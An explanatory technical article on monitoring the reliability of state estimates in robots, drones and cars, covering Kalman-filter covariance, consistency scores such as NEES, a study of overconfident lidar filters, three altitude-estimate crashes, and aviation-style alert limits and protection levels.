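# Monitoring the reliability of state estimates in autonomous systems, and how to divide effort between accuracy and monitoring

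## What a state estimator reports and what a monitor checks

A state estimator is the software in a robot, drone or self-driving car that combines sensor data into an estimate of the vehicle's state, meaning its position, orientation and velocity. No single sensor measures all of these. A camera records light, a lidar (a laser scanner) records distances to nearby surfaces, and a satellite receiver records the arrival times of radio signals. Every reading carries some error, and the rest of the vehicle's software acts on the estimate almost at once. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadrotor drone whose flight controller runs at around 200 cycles a second.

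Most estimators also report a covariance, a matrix that describes how large their errors are expected to be in each direction. An estimator can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for a few seconds while its covariance stays small. The vehicle then navigates by a wrong position without any warning. A monitor is a separate check that runs alongside the estimator and determines whether the vehicle may rely on the current estimate.

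### The estimation cycle

A robot rolling down a straight corridor must estimate its distance from the start. This example is adapted from the hallway robot in Gammelli and colleagues and keeps their noise figures. Wheel sensors count rotations, and a range sensor measures the distance to the next door, which is at 5.0 m on the robot's map. The current estimate is 2.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so the true position should lie within 0.1 m of the estimate about two times in three.

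The Kalman filter, the standard method, repeats a cycle of prediction and correction. The wheels register 0.5 m of travel, so the filter moves its estimate to 2.5 m. Because wheels slip, a step like this adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so the uncertainty grows too. Then the range sensor reads 2.4 m. Subtracting that from the door's position puts the robot at 2.6 m, which is 0.1 m further along than predicted. The difference between a new measurement and its predicted value is called the innovation. The filter now moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the measurement. This fraction, the Kalman gain, depends on how the prediction's expected error compares with the sensor's. With the uncertainties written as variances (squared standard deviations), the whole cycle fits in six lines.

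| Step | Formula | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the position | x⁻ = x + u | 2.00 + 0.50 = 2.50 m |
| Predict the variance | P⁻ = P + Q | 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020 m² |
| Compute the innovation | ν = z − x⁻ | 2.60 − 2.50 = 0.10 m |
| Compute the gain | K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R) | 0.020 / 0.0225 = 0.89 |
| Correct the position | x⁺ = x⁻ + Kν | 2.50 + 0.89 × 0.10 = 2.59 m |
| Correct the variance | P⁺ = (1 − K) P⁻ | 0.11 × 0.020 = 0.0022 m² |

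Here u is the measured travel, z the measured position, Q the variance that motion adds and R the variance of the range sensor. The sensor's standard deviation is 0.05 m and the prediction's is 0.14 m, so the corrected estimate is close to the measurement, and the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.047 m for it. If the sensor's standard deviation were ten times larger, the gain would drop to 0.07 and the measurement would barely change the estimate.

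In a linear filter such as this one, the new variance depends only on the old variance and on the values of Q and R that an engineer entered beforehand. The measurement z does not appear in the last line of the table, so the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.047 m whatever the sensor reads. Suppose someone parks a trolley one metre in front of the door. The sensor now reads 1.4 m, the software matches that distance to the door, and the measured position comes out at 3.6 m. The estimate jumps to 3.48 m while the robot stands at 2.6 m. The error is 0.88 m, almost nineteen times the standard deviation that the filter still reports. In this case the fault can be detected from the innovation, which is 1.1 m when the filter's own figures imply around 0.15 m, but somebody has to write that check.

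The values of Q and R are often rough. Chiani, Petris and Win (2026) note in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* that engineers usually tune both empirically. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* that practitioners typically choose the measurement covariances to get acceptable performance from a given robot in a given place, without trying to represent the sensor's true uncertainty. A covariance computed from such settings therefore partly reflects the tuning.

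Real vehicles estimate many quantities together, so the single variance becomes a covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each quantity, and the other entries record how the errors in each pair of quantities vary together. Chiani and colleagues work through the case of a robot that estimates its position and speed but measures only position. The filter predicts a position of 2.0 m, the sensor reads 1.8 m, and with a gain of 0.969 the position estimate falls to 1.806 m. The speed estimate also falls, from 4.0 to 3.923 m/s, although no sensor measures it. A robot that has covered less ground than predicted has probably been moving more slowly, and the off-diagonal entries represent that relationship. A wrong covariance therefore skews the filter's own corrections as well as the results of any software that uses it.

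### Odometry, inertial sensors and maps

Odometry tracks position by adding up small measured movements, as the corridor robot does with its wheels. A robot can also measure its movements by comparing successive camera images or lidar scans. The small errors in these measurements add up too, and this growing error is called drift.

An inertial measurement unit contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration. The estimator integrates acceleration once to get velocity and again to get position, so a bias (a small, steady offset in the reading) quickly leads to a large position error. An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² produces an error of 18 m after one minute. Estimators therefore estimate the biases together with the pose, which is the position and orientation. When an unmodelled disturbance upsets the sensors, however, the estimator can shift the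 biases to fit the conflicting measurements. Lanegger and colleagues call the biases a "dumping ground" for uncertainty in this situation. Small residuals don't prove that an estimate is good, because they can stay small, and the covariance can look normal, while the pose is wrong.

A robot without a map has to build one while working out where it is on that map, a task known as simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). Recognising a place it has visited before lets the software remove accumulated drift. A mistaken recognition adds error instead, and *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2025) points out that it can also leave the system overconfident in a wrong estimate.

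Filters keep only the latest state, while smoothers re-estimate earlier states as new measurements arrive. In a worked example by Chiani and colleagues, the smoother revises its estimate of the robot's speed at the first step from 3.923 to 4.655 m/s after a second position reading. Most modern SLAM systems smooth, because an extended Kalman filter for SLAM must store the correlation between every pair of landmarks. With 1,000 landmarks on a flat map, the matrix has about four million entries. Both filters and smoothers can report a covariance, but some software omits it, including DLIO, a lidar-inertial odometry package that Lanegger and colleagues ran on their drone.

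### Accuracy, consistency and integrity

In an example with numbers from *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026), two estimators, A and B, run on the same corridor robot, and each is wrong by 2 cm at every step. A reports a standard deviation of 2 cm (a variance of 4 cm²), while B reports 2 mm (4 mm²). Accuracy is the size of the errors, so A and B are equally accurate. The usual score, root mean square error, is 2 cm for both because it ignores the reported covariance.

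They differ in consistency, which is how well an estimator's actual errors match the errors its covariance predicts. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), which presents an estimator for robots in dynamic, contact-rich motion, gives the usual definition, that a consistent estimator has no systematic offset and the covariance of its actual errors matches the one it reports. Estimator B fails this test and is overconfident, as were the four lidar-inertial filters that Rønning and colleagues examined. An estimator that reports more uncertainty than its errors justify is conservative, which is safer but can make a vehicle slow down or stop unnecessarily.

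Integrity concerns errors too large for the task. Suppose the robot is approaching a doorway that leaves room for an error of 20 cm, which is its alert limit. The floor turns slippery and both estimates drift off by 50 cm. Estimator A now reports a standard deviation of 40 cm, and a simple rule stops the robot because that figure is too high. Estimator B still reports 2 mm, and the robot hits the door frame. The rule worked because A's covariance reflected the larger error, but without the rule A's robot would have hit the frame too. B's robot can also stop in time, even though its covariance is far too small, if a separate check compares the estimate with a range reading to the frame.

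*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the integrity risk of an operation as the probability that the system declares its estimate available for use, the error exceeds the alert limit, and no effective warning arrives within the permitted time. (The paper uses "credibility" to cover consistency and, more broadly, the evidence behind any claim about uncertainty or risk.) Because integrity risk is a probability and even a sound system has some, a single accident calls for an investigation but does not prove that the system exceeds its permitted risk. Nor does a small average error prove that the system stays within it. Suppose a vehicle makes ten estimates per second over a drive of about 17 minutes, and of these 10,000 estimates, 9,990 are wrong by 2 cm and ten consecutive ones by a full metre. Those ten raise the mean error only from 2.0 to 2.1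 cm, but they leave the estimate a metre off for a second, which is long enough for the vehicle to hit something.

### Alarms and their four outcomes

Nobody can compute the true error while the vehicle is operating, because that would require knowing the true position. A monitor has to work from indirect signs, such as the innovations, the reported covariance or the estimate from a second estimator, so it will sometimes be wrong. Each of its decisions has one of four outcomes.

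| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate good enough for the task | Good estimate, normal operation | False alarm |
| Error too large for the task | Undetected failure | Detected failure |

A detected failure still interrupts the task, but the vehicle can switch to a fallback such as slowing down, stopping or landing. A false alarm triggers the same fallback unnecessarily. An undetected failure, which produces no warning, is a confident failure when the error is large but the reported uncertainty is small.

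Two ratios summarise the table. Coverage is the share of failures that the monitor catches in time, and the false alarm rate is the share of good estimates on which it raises an alarm. *OLED* (2026), a study of failure detection for robots carrying out physical tasks, computes the same two ratios over whole runs. An alarm counts as false if the run recovers and succeeds. A failed run counts as detected if an alarm sounds at any point during it, and *OLED* scores timing separately. For a moving vehicle, the definition of coverage should include timing, because an alarm after a collision is too late to prevent it.

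In a drone experiment, Lanegger and colleagues tested a simple monitor that ignores the covariance and checks the velocity estimate for unusual high-frequency jitter, so it needs nothing from inside the estimator. Across three different estimators, it caught 51% to 58% of the labelled failures, and 60% to 84% of its alarms were correct. These percentages are rough because the 23 minutes of flight data contained only about a minute and a half of faulty estimates, and the labels came mostly from agreement between the three estimators, with hand labelling where several failed at once.

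False alarms reduce availability, the share of time the system is permitted to rely on its estimate. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed scoring any monitor by the hazard it removes, the hazard it leaves and the performance it takes away. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these scores to a neural network for vision-based landing that makes errors on roughly 20% of test images. With all the monitors running, the system correctly rejected about half of the error sources, with an availability loss of about 0.3. Each added monitor increased that loss.

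### Fewer failures, or more of them caught

The number of undetected failures is the number of failures multiplied by one minus the monitor's coverage, the fraction of failures it catches. Suppose a delivery robot's estimator fails 40 times in 1,000 hours and its monitor catches half of those failures, leaving 20 undetected. The team can reduce the undetected failures to 10 either by halving the estimator's failures to 20 or by raising the monitor's coverage to 75%. But the robot would stop for 30 real failures with the better monitor, compared with 10 with the better estimator, and the more sensitive monitor may also raise more false alarms.

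Improving accuracy and improving monitoring draw on the same engineers, data, computing power and test time. Engineers can use recorded drives to tune the estimator or to collect examples of its failures. They can use spare capacity on the onboard computer to process more image features or to run a second estimator for comparison. A week of testing can measure the average error on ordinary routes or look for places, such as tunnels, where the estimate fails. Sansoni and Tosetti argue that SLAM research has mostly focused on accuracy, particularly since two influential benchmarks in 2012 made trajectory error the standard measure of success. A team deploying a vehicle needs to know how much another month of work on either accuracy or monitoring would reduce undetected failures, and how many unnecessary stops it would add.

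## Checking whether an accurate estimator fails without warning

Before building a monitor, a team can check recorded drives for large errors that the estimator's covariance did not predict. It needs the estimate and covariance at every step, and a reference trajectory from a much more accurate source, such as a laser survey of the site. The team then compares each actual error with the size of error the covariance predicted. A team that already computes an average error from such recordings only has to save the covariance as well.

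### Scoring errors against the reported covariance

The usual statistic is the normalized estimation error squared (NEES). For a single quantity, it is the squared error divided by the reported variance, and it averages 1 for a consistent estimator. When the parked trolley caused an error of 0.88 m in the corridor robot's position estimate, the filter still reported a variance of 0.0022 m², which gives a NEES of about 350.

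For a position in three dimensions the error is a vector e and the covariance a matrix P, so the division becomes a multiplication by the inverse matrix:

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) weights the error in each direction by the uncertainty reported for that direction. Suppose a robot in a tunnel reports a standard deviation of 50 cm along the tunnel and 2 cm across it. An error of 50 cm along the tunnel gives a NEES of 1, while the same error across the tunnel gives 625.

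If the errors are Gaussian with zero mean and the reported covariance, the three-dimensional NEES follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its mean is 3, its median is about 2.37, and 90% of its values are below 6.25. A team can compare its own median with 2.37 and measure the share of time steps at which the NEES is below 6.25. That share is the coverage of the 90% region, the ellipsoid that should contain the true position 90% of the time.

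Rønning and colleagues compare the medians using one number, the inflation k, which is the median NEES divided by 2.37. Multiplying the reported covariance by k would bring the median NEES to 2.37. A consistent filter has a k of 1, and a k of 100 means the reported standard deviations are ten times too small. Because k uses the median, a few extreme errors do not dominate it.

An estimator could keep its NEES low by reporting an enormous covariance all the time. The Gaussian log score closes this loophole by adding a penalty for vagueness:

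log score = ½ (NEES + ln det P + d ln 2π)

Here d is the number of dimensions, and det P, the determinant of the covariance, grows with the volume of the uncertainty ellipsoid. Lower scores are better. Scores are in nats, and a score one nat lower means that the estimator gave the true position a probability density about 2.7 times higher. The table shows the calculation for estimators A and B, which both err by 2 cm at every step on the corridor robot.

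| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported variance | 4 cm² | 4 mm² (0.04 cm²) |
| NEES | 4 / 4 = 1 | 4 / 0.04 = 100 |
| Half the NEES | 0.5 | 50 |
| Half the log of the variance | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| Constant, ½ ln 2π | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Log score | 2.1 nats | 49.3 nats |

B's smaller variance improves its log score by 2.3 nats through the logarithm but worsens it by 49.5 through the NEES. The penalty for overstating uncertainty is much smaller. An estimator with the same 2 cm error and a reported standard deviation of 20 m, a thousand times too large, would score 8.5 nats. This asymmetry makes the log score good for detecting overconfidence. Rønning and colleagues also computed the energy score, which measures in centimetres how far the reported distribution lies from the true position. The score is 1.20 cm for A and 1.89 cm for B. As the covariance shrinks, the energy score approaches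 the plain error, so it barely distinguishes a very overconfident estimator from an extremely overconfident one.

NEES checks the overall scale of the covariance but not its shape. An estimator that reports too little uncertainty along a corridor and too much across it can still have an average NEES of 3. The log score penalises a wrong shape, and a team can also compute the NEES separately for each axis to find where the reported uncertainty is wrong.

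The estimate and the reference must describe the same point on the vehicle at the same moment, or the result can be wrong. If the reference point is half a metre from the estimator's origin, orientation uncertainty adds to the position uncertainty at that point, and leaving out this term makes the estimator look more overconfident than it is.

Consecutive errors also resemble each other, because drift carries over from one scan to the next. Rønning and colleagues give the example of a track with 1,000 scans, where the score has a standard deviation of 1 cm and a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring scans. Treating the scans as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.06 cm on the average score, but the correct interval is ±0.83 cm. They recommend the block bootstrap, which estimates the interval by resampling whole stretches of the track. Without it, two estimators that perform equally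 well can appear to differ.

### Four lidar filters on 67 recorded tracks

Rønning and colleagues applied these scores to four current filters. Fast-LIO2, Faster-LIO and Point-LIO combine lidar with an inertial sensor, and I2EKF-LO uses lidar alone. They also ran a smoother, GLIM, for comparison. They used the configuration supplied with each dataset, or the software's defaults if there was none. They used a fixed value for the assumed noise of the lidar points.

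Twelve of the tracks come from Oxford Spires, a dataset recorded on foot outdoors among buildings with many distinct surfaces. The other 55 come from GEODE, a dataset of scenes chosen for their degeneracy, meaning that their shape leaves some direction of motion undetermined, as in a long smooth tunnel. Each figure in the table is a median over tracks.

| Estimator | Average error, Oxford Spires | Inflation k, Oxford Spires | Average error, GEODE | Inflation k, GEODE |
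|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LIO2 | 0.09 m | 5,600 | 8.0 m | 2.2 million |
| Faster-LIO | 0.12 m | 14,000 | 1.9 m | 280,000 |
| Point-LIO | 0.23 m | 570 | 0.77 m | 1,600 |
| I2EKF-LO | 2.4 m | 6.7 million | 31 m | 23 million |
| GLIM (smoother) | 0.17 m | 30 | – | – |

The three lidar-inertial filters are accurate on Oxford Spires, with median errors under 0.3 m, but their covariances are hundreds to thousands of times too small. Fast-LIO2, the most accurate of them, has a k of 5,600, so its reported standard deviations are about 75 times too small. Across both datasets, the covariances of the four filters are too small by two to seven orders of magnitude. The 90% regions almost never contained the true position, and their median coverage was zero for every filter on both datasets.

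The most accurate filters are not necessarily the most consistent. Of the three lidar-inertial filters on Oxford Spires, Point-LIO has the largest error but by far the smallest inflation. Its assumed noise per lidar point was ten times larger than in the other filters, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

Each filter diverged (an average error of at least 5 m) on 21 to 43 of the 55 GEODE tracks. Large errors are expected in such scenes, and a vehicle could still cope with them if the reported uncertainty grew along with the error, but it grew only from millimetres to centimetres. The worst case was in an urban tunnel, where I2EKF-LO reported an uncertainty of centimetres while its position was wrong by kilometres. A rule that stops the vehicle when the reported standard deviation exceeds, say, half a metre would not have triggered.

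On the GEODE tracks where the filters stayed on course, the median NEES was still between 1,000 and 100,000, so divergence does not explain the overconfidence. Degeneracy does not explain it either. Rønning and colleagues measured how unevenly the surfaces in each scan constrained the position, and this unevenness explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the logarithm of NEES. The filters were as overconfident in scans with good geometry as in scans with poor geometry.

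Errors in the reference trajectory could make a filter look worse than it is, and neither dataset includes the uncertainty of its reference. When Rønning and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty of interpolating between reference positions, the NEES fell by at most 12%, but this correction leaves out errors in the survey itself. Alignment makes the filters look better, because before scoring, the software shifts and rotates each whole estimated track to fit the reference as closely as possible, which removes part of the error. Aligning only the starting pose raises every median k further. The choice of alignment hardly matters for filters this overconfident, but it could decide whether a well-calibrated filter passes.

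The study covers position but not orientation, and its four filters are all variants of the iterated error-state Kalman filter. Because k is a median and the coverage of the 90% region stays at zero, the two numbers describe typical overconfidence but are little help in judging how large the rarest errors get, and those are the errors that cause accidents. A team should therefore also count confident failures, which are the time steps at which the error exceeded the alert limit while the reported standard deviation stayed well below it.

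### Why the reported covariances were too small

Sansoni and Tosetti recount that Dissanayake and colleagues proved that map uncertainty in early SLAM settles to a stable value, but only for linear systems. Real robots turn and measure angles, so their equations are nonlinear, and the extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with a straight line drawn at the current estimate. Castellanos and colleagues later showed that this linearization makes the filter overconfident. Because the estimate is slightly off, the line has a slightly wrong slope, and each update removes a little uncertainty in directions that the sensors did not measure. After hundreds of updates, the covariance understates the error.

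That process is too slow to explain the 2026 result, because Rønning and colleagues found that the lidar filters' covariances were already far too small after a single update.

They traced the problem to how the filters count evidence. The filter matches the points in each new scan to flat patches of the map and treats each match as an independent measurement of the vehicle's position. Averaging N independent measurements divides the variance by N. On one Oxford Spires track, Fast-LIO2 matched about 5,700 points per scan and assigned each a variance of 0.001 m² (a standard deviation of 3.2 cm). If those points were independent and spread evenly over three axes, they would fix the position to within 0.7 mm, but the filter's actual error was about 6 cm.

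The points are not independent, because the largest errors shift the whole scan at once. A slight error in the lidar's mounting angle moves every point together, as do a timing offset between the lidar and the inertial sensor, distortion from the vehicle's motion, and drift in the map. Measuring more points on the same wall does not reduce their shared displacement.

A second weakness keeps the filters from correcting themselves. The residuals, which are the distances between the scan's points and the map surfaces they are matched to, change the position estimate but are not used to compute the covariance, as in the corridor robot's filter. A scan's total information is the number of matched points divided by the noise setting, so a scan that fits the map badly adds as much information as one that fits it well.

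Rønning and colleagues checked this by varying the noise setting and the size of the map's grid cells, which controls how many points the filter matches. If a smaller covariance reflected better information, the error would shrink with it and the NEES would stay level. In 22 of 23 combinations of filter and track, the NEES instead rose at the rate expected if only the covariance had changed. In the remaining combination, which used Point-LIO, the error grew. They could also predict the filters' reported precision almost exactly from the noise setting and the directions of the matched surfaces, without using the residuals.

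Adding one unknown displacement per scan, shared by all its points, keeps extra points from driving the uncertainty to zero, but this correction failed on the track described above. The covariance had to grow by a factor of about 2,700, and applying the correction at a single update enlarged it only about threefold. Applying it at every update made the filter consistent, but only with an assumed displacement of 1.1 m, when the innovations showed about 4 mm. The likely reason is that the shared error builds up in the map from scan to scan. The filter measures each new scan against that map and treats the map as exact, so the innovation stays small while the map and the vehicle's estimate drift together.

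Cruder fixes make the filter consistent on the same track, such as setting the noise of each lidar point to 2 m, about a hundred times the sensor's real ranging error, or counting each scan as one or two independent points instead of 5,700. A team could also multiply the reported covariance by k, but a factor fitted on easy routes may not work on hard ones. Fast-LIO2's median k is 5,600 on Oxford Spires and 2.2 million on GEODE, so multiplying its GEODE covariances by 5,600 would still leave them about 400 times too small. Point-LIO's two medians differ by less than a factor of three, although the 95% interval for its GEODE median runs from 730 to 2 million.

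GLIM was about as accurate as the lidar-inertial filters and much less overconfident, but its standard deviations were still about five and a half times too small, and its 90% regions contained the true position only 4.3% of the time. Smoothing over several scans may reduce overconfidence, but GLIM has no per-point lidar noise setting to match to the filters', so some or all of the difference could come from the configuration instead.

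### Testing two estimators against each other

Many teams have thousands of hours of recordings and no surveyed reference for most of them. Rønning and colleagues propose a test that replaces the reference with a second estimator. It takes the difference d between the two position estimates and compares it with the sum of the two reported covariances:

pairwise NEES = dᵀ (P_A + P_B)⁻¹ d

Suppose two estimators on the corridor robot disagree by 2 cm at every step, and report variances of 1 mm² and 4 mm². If both variances were right and the errors unrelated, the squared disagreement would average 5 mm². It is actually 400 mm², so the pairwise NEES is 400/5 = 80. Dividing by 0.455, the median of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, gives a pairwise inflation of about 176. At least one of the estimators must be reporting too small a variance.

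The test can prove that one of the estimators is overconfident, but it doesn't show which one, and passing it doesn't rule out overconfidence. Two estimators that use the same lidar share its calibration error, so both can be wrong by the same amount and still agree. A finding of overconfidence also assumes that the two errors don't tend to point in opposite directions, because opposite errors make the disagreement larger than either covariance would imply, even if both covariances are correct.

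On Oxford Spires, pairs of the three lidar-inertial filters gave inflations between about 180 and 330. On the GEODE tracks where both filters stayed on course, the inflations ranged from 15 to 5,800. At least one filter in every pair was therefore overconfident, and Rønning and colleagues could conclude this without a reference trajectory. They then used the reference to check the assumption about opposite errors. It held on nine of ten tracks for Fast-LIO2 paired with Faster-LIO, but on only about half for pairs that included Point-LIO. Its failures could have raised the inflation by at most a factor of 1.7, so the Oxford Spires inflations would still be above 100.

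On Oxford Spires, the inflation measured against the reference was ten to a hundred times larger than the pairwise figure. The filters may share errors that cancel in the pairwise comparison, or the reference may be inaccurate. The published data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. A team can detect overconfidence with little effort by running the pairwise test on ordinary fleet recordings, but an estimator that passes still needs to be compared with a surveyed reference.

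### Three crashes that began with a wrong altitude

The lidar study used recordings, so no vehicle acted on the bad estimates. In each of three accidents between 2016 and 2024, a vehicle acted on a wrong estimate of its height above the ground.

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public report of the agency's inquiry board, traces the crash to the opening of the parachute. The lander swung too fast for its gyroscopes to measure, and the inertial unit raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted about a second, according to an agency statement quoted in Lakdawalla (2016). By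 then the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees. The software's estimate had the lander nearly upside down, although it soon hung almost upright below its parachute.

The radar altimeter worked correctly. The software converted the radar's slanted distance readings into an altitude by multiplying them by the cosine of the estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become an altitude of −3.9 km. The software released the parachute too early. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that it then fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 150 m/s.

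Schiaparelli did have a check that compared the changes in velocity and altitude computed from the inertial unit with those from the radar. The two disagreed for more than five seconds, and the check correctly detected a problem. The designers had planned for a faulty radar but not for a wrong orientation. Because the lander could not land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use it anyway once the waiting time ran out. The software therefore combined good radar readings with a wrong orientation.

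The lander also lacked simpler checks. Tolker-Nielsen recommends testing whether the altitude is negative and whether it has jumped from 3.7 km to below ground within a second. The radar echoes alone were enough to rule out the estimated orientation, because an upside-down lander would have received none from the surface. The board thought the lander could potentially have recovered if its software had included a fallback that worked out its orientation from the radar. It also noted that if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have found the other weaknesses. One successful landing would therefore have been poor evidence that the checks worked.

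During the Japanese company ispace's lunar landing attempt on 26 April 2023, the lander's software discarded correct readings from a sensor. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander had slowed to less than 1 m/s and its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 km above the Moon. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

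The error arose as the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude correctly rose sharply. The difference between the measured and estimated altitudes exceeded the software's limit, so the software classed the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude readings from then on. SpaceNews reports that the sensor was a laser rangefinder and that its readings had agreed with the inertial estimate up to the rim. ispace had included the rule to make the control system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure", according to its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie.

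Such a rule would have protected the corridor robot, because its range reading was wrong and its prediction was right. A large innovation only shows that measurement and prediction disagree, and deciding which to reject takes further evidence. For ispace, that evidence was the terrain. The company had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and found that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain along the new route. Simulating a flight over the rim before launch could have exposed the mistake in the check.

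Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. They cut power to their propellers at heights of about 66 m and 56 m, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down", in a statement quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). The board listed the probable cause as an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update, according to a copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

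The wrong altitude reading and the shutdown in flight are well established, but accounts differ on whether rain caused the wrong reading. Claims Journal, citing NTSB documents, reports that the update had made the lidar sensors more prone to error in rain, and that light rain was falling. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the board's final report found no rain in the area that day.

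The MK30 also lacked a check that its predecessor, the MK27, had. The MK27 carried two metal prongs, called squat switches, that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27's software confirmed a landing only if two of three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Under that rule, a wrong lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers as long as both switches worked. Three people told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident.

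The removal of the switches is therefore a plausible contributing factor, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources and the published probable cause does not mention it. Amazon says it has since combined several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration said it had approved a test plan on 12 March 2025 that covered software updates, including changes to the altitude sensing.

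### From these cases to other vehicles

The three accident accounts show vehicles acting on badly wrong estimates without an effective warning. None of them gives the covariance or any other uncertainty figure that the software computed, so they do not show whether a covariance that was too small contributed. The lidar study documents covariances in detail but not what a vehicle would have done with them. It also does not establish how consistent other kinds of estimator are, including those that rely mainly on cameras or satellite signals.

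Accident reports are not enough to estimate a failure rate either, because a flight on which a check caught a wrong altitude, or on which the error did no harm, usually leaves no public record. Dividing crashes by flights does not solve this. Amazon reported 5,166 test flights of the MK30, and two crashes in that many flights would be about one in 2,600. But both crashes happened within four minutes of each other, after one software update. The rate for that version may have been far higher, and the rate for earlier and later versions close to zero.

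After much of their earlier testing, ispace had also changed its landing site and Amazon had changed its altitude software. Results from an older version or a different route are weak evidence of how often the current system fails. A team should rerun the offline test whenever the software, the sensors or the operating area changes, and count confident failures separately for each version.

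## Setting the error limit and the permitted rate of missed failures

To count confident failures, engineers need an error limit above which an estimate counts as failed. They also need a permitted rate of such failures to compare the count against. Aviation has set both numbers for satellite navigation for decades, and engineers are now adapting its method to cars and robots.

### The error limit and the quantities around it

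For a car that has to stay in its lane, the alert limit (the largest error the task can tolerate) depends on the widths of the car and the lane. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m free on each side. Steering never follows the planned path exactly, so if the designers reserve 0.3 m for control error, the lateral alert limit is the remaining 0.55 m. If the position estimate is off by more than that, the car can cross the line while the estimate still places it inside the lane.

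Small changes in lane or vehicle width can substantially change the estimator's error limit. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a study of end-to-end steering in a driving simulator, uses a 3.5 m lane and a Tesla Model 3 that measures 2.164 m with its mirrors. That leaves 0.668 m on each side for all errors combined. Reserving 0.3 m for control error would leave 0.37 m for estimation error, a third less than in the first example.

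The true error is unknown, so the vehicle's software uses a protection level, a bound that the true error should exceed only with a stated small probability. The vehicle may use its estimate while the protection level is below the alert limit. A standard deviation multiplied by some factor is not automatically a protection level. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026), which adapts the aviation method to cameras, derives the bound from a list of possible faults, a detection threshold and a share of the permitted risk for each fault.

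Integrity risk covers only errors that trigger no alarm within the time to alert. *Integrity* (2011), in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia Navipedia, defines the time to alert as the longest permitted delay between the system going out of tolerance and the alarm. A requirement should also state when this delay begins. In satellite augmentation systems, which broadcast corrections to aircraft, it can begin before the error reaches the alert limit. Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, in *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, count an error as out of tolerance once it exceeds the protection level.

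The vehicle's speed determines how long the alarm and the fallback can take. If a wrong heading estimate turns a car 1.5 degrees away from its lane at 30 m/s, it moves sideways at 0.79 m/s and covers 0.55 m in 0.7 seconds. Both the alarm and the fallback have to fit into that time. The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a time to alert of 1 second and an alert limit of 0.4 m for locating vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that second.

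Availability is the share of time in which the protection level allows operation. Continuity risk is the probability that adequate output stops during an operation, given that it was adequate at the start (Inside GNSS, 2008). A car with 99% availability loses 36 seconds of operation an hour. Those seconds could all fall in one known tunnel, which a route planner can avoid, or in 36 separate one-second dropouts, each of which may trigger a fallback in traffic.

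### Reading a Stanford diagram

After a test drive with a reference trajectory, every estimate has a known error and a protection level. The Stanford diagram plots the error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. The two are equal on the diagonal, so the protection level bounded the error at points above it and failed to at points below it. A vertical and a horizontal line mark the alert limit on each axis. The table gives an example point for each region, using the 0.55 m alert limit from the lane example.

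| Error | Protection level | Position in the diagram | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.40 m | Above the diagonal, both below the limit | Normal operation |
| 0.10 m | 0.80 m | Above the diagonal, only the protection level over the limit | Unavailable, although the estimate was good enough (a false alarm) |
| 0.70 m | 0.80 m | Above the diagonal, both over the limit | Unavailable, and the alarm was necessary |
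| 0.45 m | 0.30 m | Below the diagonal, both below the limit | Misleading information: the bound failed, but the task could tolerate the error |
| 0.70 m | 0.40 m | Below the diagonal, only the error over the limit | Hazardously misleading information: an undetected failure |
| 0.90 m | 0.70 m | Below the diagonal, both over the limit | Unavailable, so the vehicle was not using the estimate, but the bound still failed |

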